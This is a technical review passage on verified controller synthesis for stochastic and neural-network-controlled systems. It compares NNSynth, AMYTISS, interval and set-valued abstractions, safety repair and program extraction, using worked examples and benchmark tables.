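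Sun and Shoukry allow for this error by requiring a higher probability on the abstraction than the user asked for. An interval abstraction instead stores the lowest and highest probability over all the states in a cell and uses the worst case at every step. According to *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025), the reach-avoid probability computed this way is a lower bound on the true one, so any error is an underestimate.

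### Working backwards from the deadline

With one step left, the best action in a cell is the one most likely to land in the goal. With two steps left, a good action may also lead to a cell from which the last step is likely to succeed, and those probabilities are already available. Continuing in this way back to the start gives the best action for every cell at every step. This method is called backward dynamic programming. In symbols,

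$$Q_t(q,u)=\sum_{q'}\hat T(q'\mid q,u)\,V_{t+1}(q'),\qquad V_t(q)=\max_{u\in U_t(q)}Q_t(q,u),\qquad t=H-1,\dots,0.$$

$q$ is the current cell, $u$ an action and $q'$ a possible next cell. $\hat T(q'\mid q,u)$ is the probability of landing in $q'$ when the robot takes action $u$ at the centre of $q$, and $U_t(q)$ is the list of candidate actions for cell $q$ at step $t$. $V_t(q)$ is the highest achievable probability of success from $q$ with $H-t$ steps left. $Q_t(q,u)$ is the probability of success if the robot takes $u$ now and the best actions afterwards. $V$ is always 1 in the goal and 0 in the obstacle, and at the deadline it is 0 everywhere else. The controller is a table that lists the action in $U_t(q)$ with the highest $Q_t(q,u)$ for each cell and step.

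(As printed, Sun and Shoukry's formula sets $V$ to 1 in the goal only at the last step, which would give the probability of being in the goal at exactly step $H$. The version above follows their algorithm instead, which also accepts an earlier arrival.)

For the robot, the table has 1,600 × 16 = 25,600 entries. With 441 possible actions for each, there are $441^{25{,}600}$ possible tables, but the recursion finds the best one by computing only about 11 million values of $Q$. It can optimize each entry separately because the chance of success from a cell doesn't depend on how the robot got there.

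The same recursion can also evaluate an existing controller. *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) derives this version first, using the action the controller would choose instead of taking the maximum over $u$. $V_0(q)$ is then that controller's probability of success from $q$.

### Why the number of pairs explodes

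The computation has to consider every pair of a cell and an action. If an engineer divides each state variable into 40 slices and keeps the 441 actions, the numbers grow as follows:

| State variables | Cells | Cell-action pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 705,600 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 28 million |
| 5 | 102 million | 45 billion |
| 7 | 164 billion | 72 trillion |

Each pair also needs a probability for every cell the robot might land in. Lavaei and colleagues use a slightly larger grid for the robot, with 741,321 pairs. Storing every probability in four bytes would take about 5 gigabytes. Their software, AMYTISS, treats very unlikely landings as impossible and needs 482 megabytes. It can also recompute each probability each time the recursion needs it, which cuts the memory to 4 megabytes but raises the running time on a workstation from 49 to 132 seconds.

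The number of state variables a tool can handle is a useful measure only if the grid size is also given. AMYTISS computed a parking controller for a seven-variable model of a BMW, but the grid had only 157,500 cells, or between five and six slices per variable on average. Its 14-variable test case had two slices per variable and no choice of action. When slices are coarse, the centre of a cell represents the rest of the cell poorly.

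One remedy is to store fewer numbers for each pair. If independent noise acts on each coordinate, the probability of landing in a cell is the product of one probability per coordinate, so each pair on the robot's grid needs 40 + 40 numbers instead of 1,600. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds interval abstractions in this form from recorded transitions, using up to 23 times less memory than a comparable method that stores every combination. However, the number of cells stays the same, and the paper's largest example has four state variables.

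### What the network adds

NNSynth reduces the number of actions instead. It has five steps:

1. Train a network to imitate expert trajectories. If the expert supplies a cost for each state and action instead of demonstrations, use reinforcement learning.
2. Evaluate the network at the centre $c_q$ of every cell $q$, for every time step $t$. Call the resulting action $N_t(c_q)$.
3. Add nearby actions at a spacing of $\delta$ in each component of the action. These form the window $U_t(q)$.
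4. Compute transition probabilities for the actions in the windows only, and run the backward recursion. This gives a table of actions and its success probability, averaged over the cells.
5. If the average is at least $p+\varsigma$, stop. Here $p$ is the probability the user requires and $\varsigma$ is the margin for the error of the abstraction. Otherwise, train a network to copy the table, train it further on the expert's data or cost, and return to step 2.

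For an action with $m$ components, Sun and Shoukry define the window as

$$U_t(q)=\{N_t(c_q)+\delta\,(k_1,\dots,k_m)\;:\;k_j\in\{-I,\dots,I\}\},$$

where $I$ is a whole number that sets the size of the window. This gives $(2I+1)^m$ actions, but Sun and Shoukry count $I^m$ in their experiments, so $I$ there seems to be the number of values tried per component. For the robot they set $I=10$ and count 100 actions per cell instead of 441.

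The reduction in search grows with the number of action components. With four components, a full search over 21 values each covers 194,481 actions per cell, while a search over ten values each covers 10,000. But the network does not reduce the number of cells, so the method still cannot handle a plant with many state variables unless the grid is coarse.

Sun and Shoukry want a controller with a low cost as well as a high probability of success, so the fifth step turns the table back into a network. Gradient descent can lower the cost by adjusting a network's weights, but a table of cells has nothing comparable to adjust. The backward recursion ignores the cost and picks whichever action in the window has the highest probability of success. The expert's preferences therefore affect the final controller only by determining where each window lies.

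### A corridor of five cells

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells. Its charger is in cell 4, a staircase goes down from cell 5, and a wall is to the left of cell 1. Its action is the number of cells to move right, from 0 to 4. The robot moves exactly that far with probability 0.8, one cell less with probability 0.1, and one cell more with probability 0.1. If it reaches cell 5 or beyond, it falls down the stairs. It has three steps to reach the charger.

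A trained network chooses to move 1 cell from cells 1 and 2, which is sensible, and 2 cells from cell 3, which overshoots the charger. From cell 3, the robot reaches the charger only if it falls short:

$$0.8\times0+0.1\times1+0.1\times0=0.1.$$

Now let the window contain the actions within 1 of the network's choice, which in cell 3 are 1, 2 and 3. With one step left, moving 1 cell succeeds with probability 0.8. With two steps left, a robot that falls short stays in cell 3 and can try again, so the probability of success is $0.8+0.1\times0.8=0.88$. With three steps left, it is $0.8+0.1\times0.88=0.888$.

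The table shows the probabilities of success from each cell with three steps left.

| Controller | From cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own actions | 0.171 | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| The same, but moving 1 from cell 3 | 0.704 | 0.879 | 0.888 |
| Best actions in the windows | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.888 |
| Best of all actions | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.892 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the action in cell 3, even for a robot that starts in cell 1, because most of its routes to the charger pass through cell 3. If the robot is equally likely to start in each of the three cells, its average probability of success rises from about 16 per cent with the network's actions to 89 per cent with the best actions in the windows.

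The best action in cell 2 depends on the time left. With three steps left, moving 1 cell succeeds with probability 0.892 and moving 2 cells with probability 0.888, so moving 1 cell is slightly better. With two steps left, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.88, so the robot should move 2 cells, straight for the charger. The final table therefore has an entry for every time step.

The search over all actions does slightly better in cell 3 because it includes standing still. With three steps left, a robot told to stay in cell 3 may drift onto the charger but can't reach the stairs, and it still has two steps left for other actions. The network's window excludes standing still, so its result is 0.4 percentage points lower.

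### Why a bad proposal can't pass the check

The network only determines which actions the procedure considers. The recursion uses the plant model's transition probabilities to calculate how often a particular table of actions succeeds. It does not use the network's weights, its training loss or the quality of the demonstrations. If the network were replaced with random numbers, the windows would contain worse actions and the computed probability would probably be lower, but it would still be correct for the resulting table on the abstraction.

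The network therefore only proposes control actions, and the recursion checks them. A wrong proposal can waste time or prevent the search from finding a good controller, but it can't make a bad controller pass. This answers the objection that Sun and Shoukry raise against trained networks. They say that a network "contains relevant control actions", and the method is sound even if that statement is false, though it needs the statement to be true to be useful.

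In practice, "relevant" should mean that in most cells the window contains an action nearly as good as the best candidate. A cell without such an action hardly affects the average if the robot rarely visits it, but it ruins every route if it is in the only doorway between the start and the goal.

Suppose the network in the corridor chooses to move 3 cells from cell 3. The window then contains moves of 2, 3 and 4 cells, but not the move of 1 cell that reaches the charger safely. The best action in the window, moving 2 cells, succeeds with probability 0.1. The recursion partly compensates by choosing actions in other cells that avoid cell 3, such as moving from cell 2 directly to the charger. The probabilities of success are then 0.724, 0.810 and 0.100 from cells 1, 2 and 3, an average of 54 per cent. If the user requires 85 per cent, this table fails the check.

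Copying the table into a network may help, because the copied action in cell 3 is 2 instead of 3. If the copy is exact and further training doesn't change it, the next window contains 1, 2 and 3, and the second search reaches 89 per cent. But the further training uses the same data or cost as before, so it could change the action back to 3. If the first network had chosen 4, every action in the window would have led to the stairs and had a success probability of zero, so the search would have had no basis for choosing among them.

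Ordinary imitation can produce windows that contain no good actions. Suppose the expert steers left around an obstacle half the time, with action $-1$, and right the other half, with action $+1$. A network trained to minimise the squared error outputs the average, 0, which steers straight at the obstacle. A window that extends 0.5 on either side of this output contains neither of the expert's safe actions.

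*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) points out that failing to find a controller on a sound abstraction doesn't rule one out for the real system. A finer grid might reveal one, as might a wider window in NNSynth. After a fixed number of rounds, the algorithm returns its latest table even if that table hasn't reached the threshold, so the user needs to check the probability that comes with it.

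### Changing only the cells that fail

NNSynth reconsiders the action in every cell outside the goal and the obstacle. ReachECO, the method in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026), keeps the trained controller's actions wherever it can. It applies to controllers that choose a single action throughout each cell, such as the type of network Kresse and colleagues use, which can be trained by gradient descent but is equivalent to a digital circuit.

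ReachECO follows the set of reachable states forwards until part of it could enter the unsafe region. It then looks for another action in the cell where the problem arises. If none of the listed actions works, it goes back one step at a time, trying to change earlier actions. If it reaches the first step without finding a solution, it returns "unknown". Going back is necessary because a repair that looks only one step ahead can come too late. For example, a car that is already going too fast to stop can't avoid an obstacle whatever it does now.

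Repairs can also conflict with each other. These controllers ignore the time, so each cell has only one action, but two trajectories that pass through it may require different ones. Kresse and colleagues use a constraint solver to find a set of changes that satisfies all the requirements. NNSynth avoids this problem because its table has a separate entry for each time step.

The repairs can be small. In one example, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO removed it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. It isn't clear whether the violation was real or came from an overestimate of the reachable set. For a spacecraft docking task, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total, in the controller that had behaved worst in tests.

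ReachECO works on plants without random noise and, unlike NNSynth, gives a worst-case guarantee for every permitted starting state. It also keeps the trained controller in use, with a small patch that overrides it in the repaired cells. So Sun and Shoukry's claim that a network can't serve directly as the controller is too broad for networks of this kind. Like NNSynth, ReachECO has handled only plants with a few state variables.

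### What the check takes for granted

NNSynth's check is only as good as the plant model. Sun and Shoukry write the plant as

$$x(t+1)=f(x(t),u(t))+g(x(t),u(t)),$$

where $f$ is the nominal model, which the engineer must know in advance, and $g$ is the unknown error. Gaussian process regression uses data to estimate $g$ at each state and action. It gives a best guess $\mu_g$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_g$, and the abstraction then treats the next state as a Gaussian random variable with mean $f+\mu_g$ and variance $\sigma_g^2$.

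This requires the regression's uncertainty estimates to be correct. Nazeri and colleagues note that such guarantees depend on assumptions about the unknown function and the noise, and that valid uncertainty bounds are hard to get if the regression's settings are unknown. Samari and colleagues say that the mismatch between a model learned from data and the true system is hard to quantify.

Treating ignorance as noise causes a further problem. The model's true error is fixed, so if the model is wrong about a patch of floor, it is wrong in the same way every time the robot crosses that patch. But the abstraction treats the error as random and independent at each step. If the data leave a 50 per cent chance that an action gets the robot over a door sill, the abstraction gives four attempts a success probability of $1-0.5^4$, or about 94 per cent. In reality the action either always works or never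 does, so the probability should still be 50 per cent. This problem doesn't arise in the robot benchmark, where the noise is independent at each step.

The check also requires a bounded region to divide into cells, a deadline to work backwards from, and sensors that show which cell the robot is in. The deadline is a minor restriction for the robot on the square, but it rules out tasks that never end, such as returning to the charger again and again forever.

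The robot's final controller is the table. At each step it looks up the current cell and time and applies the stored action, which is the same throughout the cell. The table has 25,600 entries of two numbers each. The network that guided the search has two hidden layers of ten neurons and about 170 weights, which makes it about 300 times smaller. The network's actions also vary smoothly between cell centres, but the computed probability doesn't apply to the network, even if it agrees with the table at every centre.

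In the later *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022), Sun and Shoukry keep networks in the final controller. They constrain training so that each network in a library corresponds to one element of the abstract model. When a task arrives, they combine networks from the library into a planner with a guarantee.

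## How much does the network contribute, and how strong is the resulting guarantee?

Sun and Shoukry compared NNSynth with AMYTISS on three benchmarks, running both tools on a single processor core. The first is the robot on the square. The second is a ring of five rooms with two adjustable heaters, where every temperature must stay between 18.8 and 21.2 degrees for 8 steps. The third is a road with five sections and two controlled entrances, where no section may hold more than 10 vehicles at any of 7 steps. The success rates are averages over the cells of the finite model.

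| | Robot | Five rooms | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1,600 | 7,776 | 12,500 |
| Actions in a full search | 441 | 441 | 10,000 |
| Actions NNSynth tried per cell | 100 | 49 | not given |
| Success with NNSynth | 96% | 95% | 80% |
| NNSynth time | 49.0 s | 319.1 s | 367.7 s |
| AMYTISS time | 108.4 s | 34,640 s | 23,100 s |
| Speed-up | 2.2 | 109 | 63 |

For the rooms, NNSynth tried one ninth of the actions but finished 109 times as fast as AMYTISS, so the smaller search can't be the only reason. In a second experiment, NNSynth took 324 seconds with 49 actions per cell and 631 seconds with 100, or about 6 seconds for each extra action. At that rate, it would need about 2,700 seconds to search all 441. The network's proposals therefore make NNSynth about 8 times as fast, and the remaining factor of 13 comes from other differences between the two programs. Lavaei and colleagues designed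 AMYTISS to spread its work over many processors, but the comparison used only one core.

The same estimate for the robot gives about 160 seconds for a full search, so the proposals make NNSynth roughly three times as fast on that example. These savings are useful and should grow with the number of actions. But NNSynth takes its expert trajectories as given, 121 for the robot and 935 for the rooms, so its timings exclude the work of producing them.

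### What the proposals are worth

In the second experiment, Sun and Shoukry varied the size of the window around the network's choice.

| Actions per cell | Robot: success | Robot: time | Rooms: success | Rooms: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 21.4 s | 65% | 106.2 s |
| 16 | 81% | 23.5 s | 94% | 210.3 s |
| 49 | 90% | 31.2 s | 95% | 324.0 s |
| 100 | 96% | 48.1 s | 95% | 630.9 s |

Sun and Shoukry conclude that the robot's network is "far away from the optimal control policy", perhaps because training got stuck at a local optimum. They are probably right, but the table has no row for the network's own actions. If the network always chooses one of the four actions in the smallest window, its success on the finite model is at most 55 per cent, because having more actions to choose from can't lower the best achievable success.

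Even that is uncertain, because the counts don't match Sun and Shoukry's formula for the window. Four actions means two values per component, and a pair of values centred on the network's choice can't include that choice.

A window of 100 actions is still wide. Its ten values of each component, spaced 0.1 apart, span nearly half the range from $-1$ to $1$, so the network only has to be roughly right. One could also choose 100 actions without a network, by spacing ten values of each component evenly over the whole range and trying the same actions in every cell. Sun and Shoukry don't compare their method with this one, or with randomly placed windows. If fixed actions also reached 96 per cent, the network would have contributed nothing to the robot's success rate, and the time saved would come from trying fewer actions.

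The comparison of success rates with AMYTISS doesn't show how much the network contributes either. AMYTISS searched all 441 actions and reached 93 per cent. Sun and Shoukry credit NNSynth's narrower search for both its speed and its three extra percentage points, but leaving actions out can't raise the best achievable probability. NNSynth may gain a little because the network outputs real numbers, so its windows can contain actions between those on AMYTISS's grid. If that doesn't explain the difference, the two programs can't have been solving exactly the same problem.

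The robot model as printed can't have produced either figure, because a probable misprint in its second equation means that only noise can move the robot down. Starting positions above the goal, between heights 7 and 10, make up 15 per cent of the square. The noise is as likely to push a robot up as down, so at most half of the robots that start there reach the goal's level before they leave through the top edge. If leaving the square and starting in the obstacle both count as failures, no controller can have an average success rate above 88.5 per cent.

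### Copying the table back into a network

A third experiment tested the loop in which NNSynth trains a network to copy the table and then searches again around the network's actions. Each round included 50 epochs, or passes through the training data. The robot's success rate after rounds one to five was 30, 64, 82, 88 and 90 per cent. It was 54 per cent when the network trained for 250 epochs without a break, followed by a single search.

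The comparison equalized the amount of training but not the amount of searching. The recursion picks each table for its probability of meeting the specification, so a network that copies the table learns something missing from the expert's trajectories. This explains why the loop helps, but not why it needs a network, since NNSynth could centre the next window on the table's own actions. Sun and Shoukry don't test that alternative. A network is needed if the engineer also wants to lower a cost function by gradient descent.

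Widening the window may also be faster. Sun and Shoukry don't state the window size for this experiment, but 54 per cent is close to the 55 per cent they found with four actions. If they used four actions here, five rounds would take at least 107 seconds at the speed in the table above, while a single search with 49 actions reaches the same 90 per cent in 31 seconds.

For the cost, Sun and Shoukry prove a regret bound. It limits how far the average cost of the tables over $K$ rounds can exceed the cost of the best table that meets the specification. With a suitable learning rate, the excess is at most a constant times

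$$\lambda L_{nn}+\sqrt{\tfrac1K+\delta I+\lambda L_{nn}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the cell size, $L_{nn}$ limits how sharply the network's output can change, and $\delta I$ is the distance from the centre of the window to its edge. The bound is therefore small only if the window is narrow, but the robot needed a wide one to succeed. The proof also assumes that the cost is convex, so the average of two controllers has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. This assumption fails if collisions are heavily penalised and the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, as in the earlier example of averaged turns.

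### From the finite model to the plant

All these success rates describe the finite model, in which the centre of each cell stands for the whole cell. Sun and Shoukry's Theorem 4.1 carries a result over to the continuous plant. If the average success on the finite model is at least $p+\varsigma$, then the plant under the same table meets the specification with average probability at least $p$. The margin, which they take from the survey by Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, is

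$$\varsigma=\lambda\,H\,A\,L.$$

$H$ is the horizon, $A$ is the area of the state space, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the transition density. The density at any landing point changes by at most $L$ per unit that the starting state moves.

The formula holds because, if a robot starts a distance $\lambda$ from the centre of its cell, the density at each landing point is off by at most $\lambda L$. Adding this up over every possible landing point gives an error of at most $\lambda L A$ for one step, and the errors of $H$ steps add up to at most $\lambda L A H$.

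Sun and Shoukry don't work out the margin for their benchmarks, but for the robot it takes one line. A Gaussian density in two dimensions with standard deviation $\sigma$ is steepest at a distance $\sigma$ from its peak. With $\sigma^2=0.75$, and with a plant that shifts all starting points equally under the same action,

$$L=\frac{e^{-1/2}}{2\pi\sigma^3}\approx 0.149,\qquad \varsigma\approx 0.5\times16\times400\times0.149\approx 476.$$

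A success rate can't exceed 1, so no table can reach $p+476$, and the theorem guarantees nothing at this grid size. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would require cells with sides of about 0.00005, or about $1.4\times10^{11}$ cells instead of 1,600.

The formula is much too pessimistic for this robot because it multiplies the steepest slope of the density by the whole area of 400, although nearly all the probability lies within a few units of the peak. Comparing the bell curves for a cell's centre and its corner directly gives a sharper estimate, in which the probability of landing in any given region changes by at most 0.162. Over 16 steps this adds up to 2.6, which is still useless as a margin, but about 4.3 million cells would be enough for a margin of 0.05. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, point out that the error bounds from this kind of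 method vanish as the grid becomes finer, but they call the bounds loose.

For the five rooms, the theorem's margin exceeds a trillion, and the loose formula is only part of the problem. If the noise term in the printed model is standard Gaussian, each temperature changes randomly by about 0.01 degrees per step, while a cell is 0.4 degrees wide. In the finite model, the next cell is therefore almost certain, although a room whose temperature is at the edge of its cell may well move to a different one.

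Sun and Shoukry also simulated the rooms from 100 starting states, and every temperature stayed within its limits. Those states can't be an even sample, however. An unheated room cools below the 18.8-degree limit at the next step if it and both its neighbours start close to that limit, whatever the heaters do. With the printed coefficients, this would happen in about 7 or 8 of every 100 evenly drawn starts.

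The robot's 96 per cent is thus the average success rate over the cells of a finite model, with no useful bound on how much lower the continuous robot's rate may be. If the average includes the obstacle's cells, 96 per cent is the highest possible score, and the table succeeds almost every time from every other cell. A controller with the same actions may do as well on the continuous square, but Theorem 4.1 doesn't prove that it will.

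### Two numbers for each transition

A tighter method builds the error into the finite model instead of adding a margin at the end. The interval abstraction mentioned earlier, formally called an interval Markov decision process, does this. For each transition, it stores a lower and an upper bound on the probability from any point in the cell. In the earlier example, the bounds for landing in the goal are 0.536 and 0.565.

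The backward recursion then assumes the worst. For each action, an imaginary adversary picks the transition probabilities within the intervals that make success least likely, and the controller chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose an action has these possible outcomes:

| Next cell | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Chance of success from there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
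| Open floor | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Obstacle | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.85, so the adversary has 0.15 left to distribute. It gives 0.10 to the obstacle, which is then at its upper limit, and 0.05 to the open floor. The guaranteed chance of success is $0.50+0.35\times0.8=0.78$. The distribution most favorable to the robot gives 0.10 to the goal and 0.05 to the open floor, for a chance of 0.88. The true probability is between 0.78 and 0.88.

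Unlike a fixed margin, the gap between these bounds doesn't have to grow with every step. Suppose that the robot can aim at the centre of the goal again whenever it misses, and ignore the obstacle and the edges of the square. After one try its chance of success is between 0.536 and 0.565. After five tries it is between

$$1-0.464^5\approx0.978\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.435^5\approx0.984.$$

The result is also a stronger kind of guarantee than NNSynth's average. *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) states that the true probability lies between the two bounds from every starting state, so a user can see which starting states are safe enough.

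Adams and colleagues model the plant with neural networks and add Gaussian noise. Each action selects one of a few networks, and a network can represent the plant together with a feedback controller, which may itself be neural. They enclose each network's output between linear functions to bound where the states in a cell can go, and then compute the intervals.

They begin with a coarse grid and repeatedly split the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. A cell gets a high score if the two bounds on its success are far apart and if the probabilities of entering it are also uncertain. Their three case studies ran on a laptop:

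| Task | State variables | Final number of cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit two regions and avoid an obstacle | 2 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Overtake an obstacle with a car | 3 | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Reach a region and avoid an obstacle | 5 | 15,000 | 2 hours |

For the car, a uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have needed about five times as many cells. The cells had to be small near the corners of the obstacle, but coarse cells were enough over most of the road. The networks for the five-variable plant had five hidden layers of 100 neurons each but only three actions to choose from, so these times don't show how the method would perform with 441 actions.

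### Keeping track of the noise

Intervals can still lose information. Suppose that one fifth of the noise values always carry the robot to either cell A or cell B, depending on where in its cell it starts. The robot might miss either one, so the lower bound for each is zero. An adversary constrained only by the intervals may give both cells a probability of zero, although the robot must land in one of them at least a fifth of the time.

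Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, avoid this with set-valued Markov decision processes. They divide the possible noise values into pieces. For each piece $c$, the model stores its probability $P(c)$ and the set $S_c$ of cells where the robot might land. The adversary can choose a cell only from that set, so the guaranteed value of an action is

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\min_{q'\in S_c}V(q').$$

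If the probability of success is 0.9 from A and 0.8 from B, that fifth of the noise contributes at least $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. In the interval model, it might contribute nothing. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that the set-valued bounds are never looser than the interval bounds when both models use the same cells and pieces of noise.

The table shows their results for two simulated vehicles and for a set of four rooms. The guarantees are averages over 100 randomly chosen cells, and the simulated figures come from 1,000 trajectories per cell.

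| System | Cells | Noise pieces | Guaranteed success, intervals | Guaranteed success, sets | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 64.5% | 92.3% | over 99% |
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 95.7% | 98.4% | over 99% |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 4.8% | 41.1% | 87% and 91% |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 47.9% | 70.7% | 88% and 91% |
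| Four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 85.7% | 97.5% | 100% |

Where there are two simulated figures, the first is for the interval model's controller and the second for the set-valued model's. The controllers for the three-variable vehicle succeeded far more often than guaranteed. With 37 pieces of noise, the interval model guaranteed success in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, but its controller succeeded in 87 per cent. A low guarantee may therefore mean only that the grid is coarse. The set-valued model gives tighter bounds but takes longer. With 101 pieces, computing the controller and its bounds took 24 minutes, compared with 7 for the interval model.

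The four-room case is the closest to NNSynth, because there Gracia and Lahijanian checked a given look-up table over 15 steps instead of searching for a controller. An engineer could check a table from NNSynth in the same way and obtain a lower bound for every starting cell. The network's windows would also work with either kind of model, since the search could compute intervals or sets for only the actions the network suggests.

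### Does a finer grid always help?

With intervals, a finer grid may not tighten the bounds. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) examine a common way of computing the intervals, which encloses all the states a cell can reach under each piece of noise. A piece counts towards the lower bound for a next cell only if the enclosed set fits entirely inside that cell. If the plant stretches cells, the set may never fit, because a finer grid shrinks the target cells as well. They construct an example in which the bounds remain at 0 and 1 however fine the grid becomes.

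For set-valued models, the gap between the bounds provably shrinks to zero if the plant is sufficiently smooth and the noise is bounded. In a test with one room, the temperature had to reach a band half a degree wide within 20 steps. After eight refinements, with 1,280 cells, the set-valued bounds were within 2 percentage points of each other, while the interval bounds had not improved.

The robot on the square does not have this problem, even though its noise is unbounded. The noise is Gaussian and adds to the next position, so one can compute the exact lowest and highest probability of each transition, as in the example with the goal. Gracia and Lahijanian note that the intervals between such probabilities do tighten as the grid becomes finer.

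### Fitting the grid to a trained network

When the controller already exists, its behaviour can guide the placement of the cells. In *S³*, Peper, Gast and colleagues (2026) do this for plants without noise. Their finite model lists every cell the closed loop might enter next, so it never misses a real transition, but it also allows trajectories the plant can't follow. They estimate how far these false trajectories stray from the real ones and use gradient descent to move the cell boundaries until the estimate is small. The model stays sound wherever the boundaries end up, because the program recomputes an overestimate of the transitions each time.

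One of Peper and colleagues' test cases is the mountain car, a simulated car with a weak engine that must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The controller is a neural network that others had trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers compared S³ with a method that splits cells after each false alarm, and with one that gives all cells the same, carefully chosen shape. The closed loop succeeds from a certain region of starting states, and they measured how much of that region each method could verify.

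| System | Slices per variable | Splitting after false alarms | One shape for all cells | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 50 | 23% | 22% | 25% |
| Vehicle, 3 variables | 100 | 45% | 81% | 79% |
| Mountain car | 70 | 13% | 17% | 23% |
| Mountain car | 100 | 44% | 28% | 30% |

No method was best in every case. Splitting after false alarms gave the best result for the mountain car on the finer grid, but it took 124 seconds, compared with 23 for S³. For the vehicle with 100 slices per variable, the times were 71 and 18 minutes, respectively. Although the mountain car has only two state variables, even with 10,000 cells the best method left more than half of the network's successful starting states without a proof.

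## In what other forms can a network's behaviour be extracted and checked?

NNSynth's table grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Other researchers have turned trained networks into short programs, decision trees or finite-state machines, or have verified several networks and chained them together. These approaches differ in which object the proof covers and whether that object controls the plant.

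| Form | What the proof covers | What controls the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Program | the program | the program, or the network with the program as a fallback |
| Decision tree | the tree | the tree |
| Finite-state controller | the finite-state controller | the finite-state controller |
| Chain of networks | the networks in a fixed order | the same networks in the same order |
| Compressed table | a network and a list of exceptions | the same network and list |

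### A short program that imitates the network

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a trained network and a template for a program. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the template is

$$u=\theta_1\eta+\theta_2\omega,$$

where $\eta$ is the pendulum's angle and $\omega$ its angular velocity. The search for the two coefficients uses the network only as an oracle, which gives its action for any state, and ignores its weights. It starts with both coefficients at zero and repeats four steps:

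1. Pick a random direction in which to change the coefficients.
2. Let the program control a simulated pendulum twice, with the coefficients shifted slightly in that direction and then slightly the opposite way.
3. Score each run by how closely the program's actions match the network's in the states it visits, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
4. Move the coefficients towards the better of the two.

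As in DAgger, the copy controls the system while the expert supplies the correct actions, but here the expert is a network, which can produce an action for any state with almost no computation. The search finds $u=-12.05\eta-5.87\omega$, which opposes both the tilt $\eta$ and the angular velocity $\omega$.

Zhu and colleagues then look for a polynomial barrier function $E$, with the sign reversed from the earlier definition, so that $E$ is positive at the unsafe states and at most zero at the starting states. They also require that $E$ never rises from one step to the next. This is stricter than necessary, but it makes the search easier because the average of two polynomials that meet all three conditions also meets them, and efficient solvers exist for problems with this property.

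The size of the polynomial limits the method. A polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients for two state variables and 4,845 for sixteen. At degree 8, it has 735,471 for sixteen. For a platoon of eight cars, which has sixteen state variables, the solver needed nine minutes at degree 4 and found nothing within two hours at degree 8.

If the solver finds no polynomial, the program may be unsafe or the polynomial's degree may be too low, and the failure doesn't show which. Zhu and colleagues therefore pick one starting state and keep halving the region of starting states around it until they can prove some program safe there. They then pick a starting state outside the region where $E\leq 0$, which is usually larger than the halved region, and repeat until every starting state is covered. Each round adds a branch to the final program.

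One example is an oscillator with position $x$ and velocity $y$. It starts with $x$ between $-2.5$ and $2.5$ and $y$ between $-2$ and $2$, and both must stay within $\pm5$. The first branch, $u=0.39x-1.41y$, is proved for a region that includes the corner $(-2.5,\,2)$ but not the point $(2.249,\,2)$. The second branch, $u=0.88x-2.34y$, covers that point but not the corner. Together the two regions contain every starting state, and the system can never leave their union. The halving always ended in the experiments, although in principle it could go on forever.

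Zhu and colleagues obtained a verified program for each of 15 benchmarks with 2 to 18 state variables, taking between 41 seconds and 20 minutes per benchmark. The programs had at most four branches, and the proofs hold for runs of any length. The difficulty of a proof depends on the program and the plant but not on the size of the network, which had up to 1,200 neurons in these tests.

### What the program costs

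A program that imitates a network can be much slower at its task. The table shows six of the benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues ran each network 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The last two columns give the average number of steps before the system settles.

| Benchmark | State variables | Failures, network alone | Interventions by the program | Steps, network with fallback | Steps, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
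| Satellite | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 9.7 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

Across all 15 benchmarks, the program typically took about a third longer than the network with its fallback, and on the self-driving car it took 3.5 times as long. Zhu and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the network in control. At each step, the network's action goes ahead if the plant model predicts that it would lead to a state in the region proved for the program. Otherwise the program acts, and the proof ensures that its action keeps the system in the region, so the combination has a guarantee that the network alone lacks.

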